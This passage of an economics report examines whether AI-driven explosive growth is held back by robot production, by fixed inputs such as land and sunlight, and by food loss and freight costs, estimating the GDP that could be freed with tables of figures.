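In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Robots have improved quickly since. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and described a trial in which a humanoid robot packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. The same month the testing firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

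Either result would have been remarkable two years ago, but neither means that robots can almost run a factory unattended. Failures compound as they do in Kremer's model, so a robot with a 96 percent chance of success at each step would have only a 44 percent chance of completing a 20-step assembly without a failure. It could try again after dropping a part, but not always after bending one. Such robots can be useful long before they are reliable if a person deals with the failures, but then the number of robots again depends on the number of people.

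Binder argues that robots are limited by their control rather than their hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so machines can already do skilled work when a competent mind controls them. This is persuasive for tasks that people have done by remote control, but less so for tasks like feeling for a leak behind a boiler, because robots still have a poor sense of touch. Binder also concedes that today's AI is not close to doing everything a person can do at a computer.

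MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that manufacturers made about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and had made 100,000 in total. Binder's faster scenario has 20 million within about four years of full automation. To get there from 100,000, the number would have to double roughly every six months, whereas established kinds of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Binder cites.

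Robots should get cheaper as more are built. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Solar panels became about 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of the total installed. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 once 100,000 times as many had been built. However, solar power took almost fifty years to grow that much.

### Inputs that cannot multiply

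People can build more chip plants, turbines and robots, though perhaps slowly, but they can't add land or sunlight, so how much these limit growth depends on what can replace them.

| Input | Can people make more? | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Yes, within a few years | Software that needs less memory |
| Gas turbines | Yes, within a few years | Solar panels with batteries, piston engines, fuel cells |
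| Large transformers | Yes, within a few years | Few, apart from repairing old ones or generating power on site |
| Copper | Yes, at rising cost | Aluminium, for most wiring |
| Cheap oil | No | Electricity, or fuel made from coal or gas |
| Land | Hardly any | Taller buildings, indoor farms |
| Sunlight on Earth | No | Nuclear power, solar power in space |
| Growing seasons | Only by breeding faster crops | Artificial light, food from microbes |

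How much copper limits a solar build-out depends on the design of the solar plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a build-out of 3,600 terawatts. Current solar plants use 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so building that much would take 20 billion tonnes, about three times all the copper that geologists have found or expect to find. Binder's minimal design needs about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt, or 3.2 billion tonnes in all, which is less than half of that total. Aluminium wire could replace much of that copper. It needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

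Other materials run short sooner. Binder's design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use. Seawater could supply plenty of iodine at a higher cost, and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

Sunlight is a harder limit, though a distant one. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could increase energy use a hundredfold. Their figure counts all the energy in the light, but panels that convert a fifth of it produce about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. With those panels, a hundredfold increase, to 2,000 terawatts, would require covering 50 million square kilometres, or a third of the world's land. Covering all the land would give about 6,000 terawatts, which energy use would reach in 22 years if it grew 30 percent a year. Halving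 the energy needed per unit of output would postpone the limit by less than three years.

Nuclear power avoids the shortage of sunlight, but it heats the planet. Producing 2,000 terawatts from fission or fusion would add about 3.9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar farms in space could supply far more energy, but any of it used on Earth would also end up as heat. A tenfold increase in energy use, by contrast, would need solar panels on about 5 million square kilometres, a little more than half the Sahara. So energy could support explosive growth for about a decade before finding land for solar panels became a serious problem.

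Land once limited the whole economy. *Explosive growth from substitution* cites a model by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson that attributes much of Britain's growth in the Industrial Revolution to its falling dependence on land. For example, coal from a small mine could replace firewood from a large forest. Food and housing could also come to need less land, but only up to a point. Robots could build a hundred-storey tower cheaply, but they couldn't give everyone in it a garden or a short walk to the beach. If land accounts for 5 percent of spending, a fixed supply would eventually cap output at 3.6 times today's level if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, or 20 times if it is 0.5.

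Crops need land and time. Spring wheat takes about four months to grow and winter wheat about nine, and a new apple tree takes several years to bear much fruit. Artificial light can shorten some of these times. Breeders who light spring wheat for 22 hours a day get up to six generations a year.

Growing staple food indoors takes a lot of electricity. A person eats about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If lamps and plants together turn 3 percent of the electricity into edible grain, feeding one person would take about 97 kilowatt-hours a day, and feeding the world would take more than one and a half times all the energy people use now. The electricity would cost about $15 per person per day at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, or about $1 at one cent. Companies have also begun growing edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity, which doesn't require farmland or a growing season.

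Growing seasons may hold back total growth less than the other limits, because people do not want ten times as much food when they become ten times as rich. The seasons matter more when a harvest fails. Until indoor farming is cheap, people will have to store enough grain to last until the next good harvest, and some of it will spoil.

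## What removing the losses would add to output

The quickest way to get more food, without waiting for another growing season, is to stop losing what farmers have already harvested. FAO puts losses between harvest and the shop at 13.4 percent. Ending them would raise the amount of food that reaches shops by 15.5 percent:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.134) = 1.155

If shops, food services and households also stopped wasting 19 percent of the food available to them, people could eat 43 percent more:

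1 ÷ (0.866 × 0.81) = 1.43

Both results are upper limits, because food prices would fall and farmers would grow less. The second result also mixes FAO's price-weighted percentage with one that UNEP's *Food Waste Index Report 2024* (2024) bases on fresh mass, including peel and bones. People now eat 81 kg of every 100 kg that reaches shops. If a third of the waste is inedible, they could eat only about 13 kg more, and the total gain falls from 43 percent to 34 percent.

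The inedible share could be larger. Households produce 60 percent of the waste, according to *World squanders over 1 billion meals a day* from UNRIC, a United Nations information office. That is 11 percent of the food available. But UNEP's *Food Waste Index 2024 key messages* (2024) puts household waste at the equivalent of at least one billion edible meals a day, or 4 percent of the 24 billion meals that eight billion people would eat at three a day. UNEP calls its assumption about edibility "very conservative", so the edible food that households waste is probably between 4 and 11 percent of the total.

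The next table spreads each gain over 15 years and shows how long an economy growing at 30 percent a year would take to add the same amount. The last row uses Champions 12.3's higher estimate, which includes losses during the harvest.

| What ends | Extra food | Growth per year over 15 years | Time needed at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses before the shop (13.4%) | 15.5% | 1.0% | 7 months |
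| Those losses and all later waste (30%) | 43% | 2.4% | 16 months |
| Loss and waste at the higher estimate (40%) | 67% | 3.5% | 23 months |

The gains are limited to food and can happen only once. Growth of 30 percent a year would make the whole economy 51 times as large over the same 15 years.

### From food to GDP

If food takes a tenth of all spending and 30 percent of it never gets eaten, eliminating the losses would free at most 3 percent of GDP for other things, with people eating the same amount. Americans spent $2.51 trillion on food in 2025, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Total U.S. food spending reached $2.51 trillion in 2025* (2026). That is about 8.2 percent of GDP, so the upper limit for the United States is about 2.4 percent.

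The true figure is probably lower. ReFED's *Progress on the Plate* (2026) estimates that 29 percent of the US food supply is surplus but values that surplus at $380 billion, or 1.3 percent of GDP. When lettuce rots at the packing house, only the cost of growing and packing it is lost, whereas the price of a restaurant salad also covers the restaurant's wages and rent. Restaurants and other away-from-home outlets now account for 56 percent of US food spending.

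A better calculation therefore treats farming separately. If all loss and waste ended and people ate the same amount, farmers could grow 30 percent less. Shops and kitchens would handle only 19 percent less, because food lost earlier never reached them. *Measuring Employment and Job Quality in Agrifood Systems* (Corong, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) estimates the shares of 2017 GDP that came from farming and from the rest of the food system, including its suppliers. The last column adds 30 percent of the first share to 19 percent of the second.

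| Countries | Farming, share of GDP | Rest of the food system, share of GDP | GDP freed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 29.3% | 12.2% | 11% |
| Lower-middle-income | 14.9% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Upper-middle-income | 7.0% | 10.1% | 4.0% |
| High-income | 1.5% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| World | 4.3% | 9.6% | 3.1% |

These figures are somewhat too high because farming here includes forestry and crops such as cotton. They also apply the world's average loss rates to every group of countries. The size of the food system is fairly well established. Counting products such as clothing and wood as well, Corong and colleagues put it at 15.2 percent of world GDP, and *Estimating value added from the world's agrifood systems* (Schneider Lecy, Yi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 15.4 percent for 2019.

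Measured GDP would rise by only about half of the 3.1 percent. The other half comes from purchases that households waste, which GDP already includes. A family that stops wasting $500 of food and spends the money on shoes gains the shoes, but its total spending stays the same.

### From freight to GDP

US businesses spent $2.40 trillion on logistics in 2025, or 7.8 percent of GDP, according to *State of the Logistics Union 2026* (Gilmore, 2026). Transport accounted for 62 percent of this and holding stock for 30 percent. Logistics spending was 10.2 percent of GDP in 2022. The drop of 2.4 percentage points is as large as the most that ending US food loss and waste could save, and no growth boom followed. Lower freight rates probably account for some of the drop, and they shift money from carriers to their customers without saving any trucks or fuel.

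Better decisions could cut the trucking bill in the earlier tomato example by at most about a third. If the same were true of all logistics, the savings would be at most 2.6 percent of GDP.

In the limiting case, logistics costs nothing and takes no time. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the effect of making a group of tasks free gives the gain in output, using a cost share of 7.8 percent. Their formula assumes that the displaced drivers, trucks and warehouses stay idle. The last column instead assumes that they all move to other work and are as productive there as the people and equipment already doing it.

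| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Displaced resources stay idle | Displaced resources move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 18% |

Even an 18 percent gain from freight and a 3.1 percent gain from food would together raise output by only about a fifth, or 1.3 percent a year if spread over 15 years. Removing these losses therefore cannot produce explosive growth. The calculation leaves out trade that never happens because freight is too slow or expensive, but that trade would have to be many times larger than the savings to change this conclusion.

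Continued waste would not prevent explosive growth either, but a failure to expand capacity could. An economy that always throws away 30 percent of its food can still double every 2.6 years if production does. But if freight capacity stayed at today's level while everything else grew without limit, output could never exceed 3 times its present level at σ = 0.3, or 13 times at σ = 0.5, given freight's cost share of 7.8 percent. Reaching those ceilings in 15 years would take average growth of 7.6 or 18.5 percent a year, both well below 30 percent. Making freight free would add between 3.5 and 18 percent to output, while failing to build more of it could prevent most of the growth that forecasters expect. For explosive growth, the number of new trucks, ports and power stations therefore matters far more than how efficiently people use the existing ones.

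### How the food losses divide by kind

No published study divides the world's food losses into information, equipment and chosen losses. The ranges below are this report's own rough estimates, based on the trials and surveys in earlier sections. All figures are percentages of harvested food.

| Where | Total | Information | Equipment | Chosen and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shop | 13.4 | 1.3–4.0 | 3.4–6.7 | 2.7–8.7 |
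| Shops | 2.0 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–1.5 |
| Food services | 4.6 | 0.9–2.3 | 0–0.5 | 1.8–3.7 |
| Households | 9.9 | 1.5–3.0 | 0–1.0 | 5.9–8.4 |
| All | 29.9 | 4–10 | 4–9 | 11–22 |

The estimates assume that better decisions could prevent 10 to 30 percent of the losses that occur before food reaches the shop. The upper figure matches the drop that Tanzanian farmers reported after a storage course, and it is generous because their practices seemed to change little. The sardine crews in Kerala did far better, but they had buyers a short boat ride away, and few sellers do. For better equipment, the assumed range is a quarter to a half. A quarter is roughly what the world would save if every region lost as little as rich ones. The upper figure is higher because equipment helps some crops much more. Airtight bags cut losses by 73 percent in Tanzania, but the estimate stays well below that because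 Ethiopian farmers with cheap pesticides gained almost nothing from the same bags.

Estimates of how much food waste shops could prevent with better information run from 15 percent, the cut that two US chains reported after adopting AI ordering, to 48 percent, the most that the Eindhoven researchers considered preventable in a store. Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment's *2024 Year-End Data Report* (2025) shows a drop between the two, of about 30 percent, on the US West Coast, where the share of food left unsold at reporting grocers fell from 4.5 percent in 2019 to 3.1 percent in 2023. These grocers account for about half the region's grocery market and chose to take part, so others may have done less. Nearly all the improvement came by 2022. A national group of retailers that ReFED tracks cut its unsold share by only 1.1 percent between 2023 and 2024, from 2.94 to 2.90 percent of food.

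The food service figures come from the kitchens with automatic trackers, where waste fell by 23 to 51 percent at four sites and rose at the fifth. The household figures rely mainly on the Norwegian families, whose waste was 29 percent lower a year after they began recording it. Neither study had a control group. The household figures also include a small allowance for missing equipment, because UNEP finds that people in hotter countries tend to waste more food at home. Refrigerators might prevent some of this waste, though UNEP suggests it may arise partly because people there eat more fresh food with a lot of peel.

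The last column is mostly chosen loss, but it also includes food that rules keep off the shelf and parts that nobody would eat. In ReFED's breakdown of US surplus food by cause, trimmings and by-products make up 30 percent, which suggests how large the inedible share may be. Concerns about date labels account for 5 percent. Excess and spoiled food, the losses that better forecasts and storage could do most to prevent, make up 37 percent. That is within the 25 to 64 percent that the table implies for information and equipment together, although the US figures also include crops left in the field.

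If people made better decisions with what they have now, they could eat about 6 to 15 percent more from the same harvests, or eat the same and free roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent of world GDP. These estimates assume people follow good advice. ReFED's interviews with more than 35 experts suggest that scattered data, institutional resistance and people's habits limit AI's effect on food waste far more than technical weaknesses do.

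Chosen losses, by definition, cost more to prevent than the food is worth to people, so ending them at today's costs would make people worse off. The full 3.1 percent of GDP cannot be gained unless prevention gets cheaper. ReFED has modelled 47 measures that would together keep 20 million of the 70 million tons of US surplus food from going to waste each year. It estimates their net benefit at $62 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP, roughly what the US economy adds in a month of ordinary growth. Some of the largest measures by weight are composting and other recycling, which do not give people more food to eat.

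### Why food counts for less as people get richer

Americans spent 17.0 percent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and 9.5 percent in 2019, according to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) release reprinted by Agri Marketing. The share was 9.7 percent in 2025, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. consumers spent 9.7 percent of their disposable personal income on food*. Spending on food to eat at home has fallen to 4.8 percent of income, while the share spent on eating out has risen since 1997.

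Faster growth would shrink food's share of spending further. Suppose food starts at a tenth of spending, and over 15 years the economy becomes 51 times as large while spending on food doubles. Food's share would fall to 0.4 percent. Wasting 30 percent of that food would then cost about 0.1 percent of GDP, down from 3 percent, even though the wasted food would be worth twice as much.

The low share reflects how plentiful food is, and it would rise quickly in a shortage. If a 1 percent price rise makes people buy 0.5 percent less, as in the earlier rebound example, a harvest 10 percent too small pushes prices up by about 20 percent. GDP at normal prices therefore understates what stored grain is worth in a bad year.

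### What GDP misses in a hungry household

Food and non-alcoholic drinks account for nearly 25 percent of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank. FAO estimates that 23 percent of the region's food is lost before it reaches shops. Cutting losses to 10 percent, the rate in rich regions, would let people eat the same amount with 14 percent less production (1 − 0.77/0.90), which could free as much as 3.6 percent of the region's GDP.

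Removing the losses would save poor families a larger share of their income than it would save richer families. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that food at home accounts for nearly 60 percent of household spending in Nigeria. If better storage and roads lowered food prices by 10 percent, a family that lives on $1,000 a year and spends $600 of it on food would save $60, or 6 percent of its income. An American family that earns $100,000 and spends 4.8 percent of it on food at home would save $480, or about 0.5 percent.

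Measured in dollars, as in GDP, the American family's gain is eight times as large. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, which would make the poorer family's $60 worth 12.5 times as much as the American family's $480. Even this may understate the difference if the $60 buys meals for a child who would otherwise go without, because GDP includes the price of the meals but not the harm to the child's health that they prevent.

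Less waste in rich countries would help these families only indirectly. UNEP calculates that the edible food households throw away would provide 1.3 meals a day for everyone affected by hunger. But most of it is scattered across millions of kitchens, already bought and often cooked. If those households bought less, world prices would fall, and some of the benefit would reach poor families that buy food. Poor farmers who sell more food than they buy would lose income, unless they also reduced their own crop losses enough to make up for the lower price.
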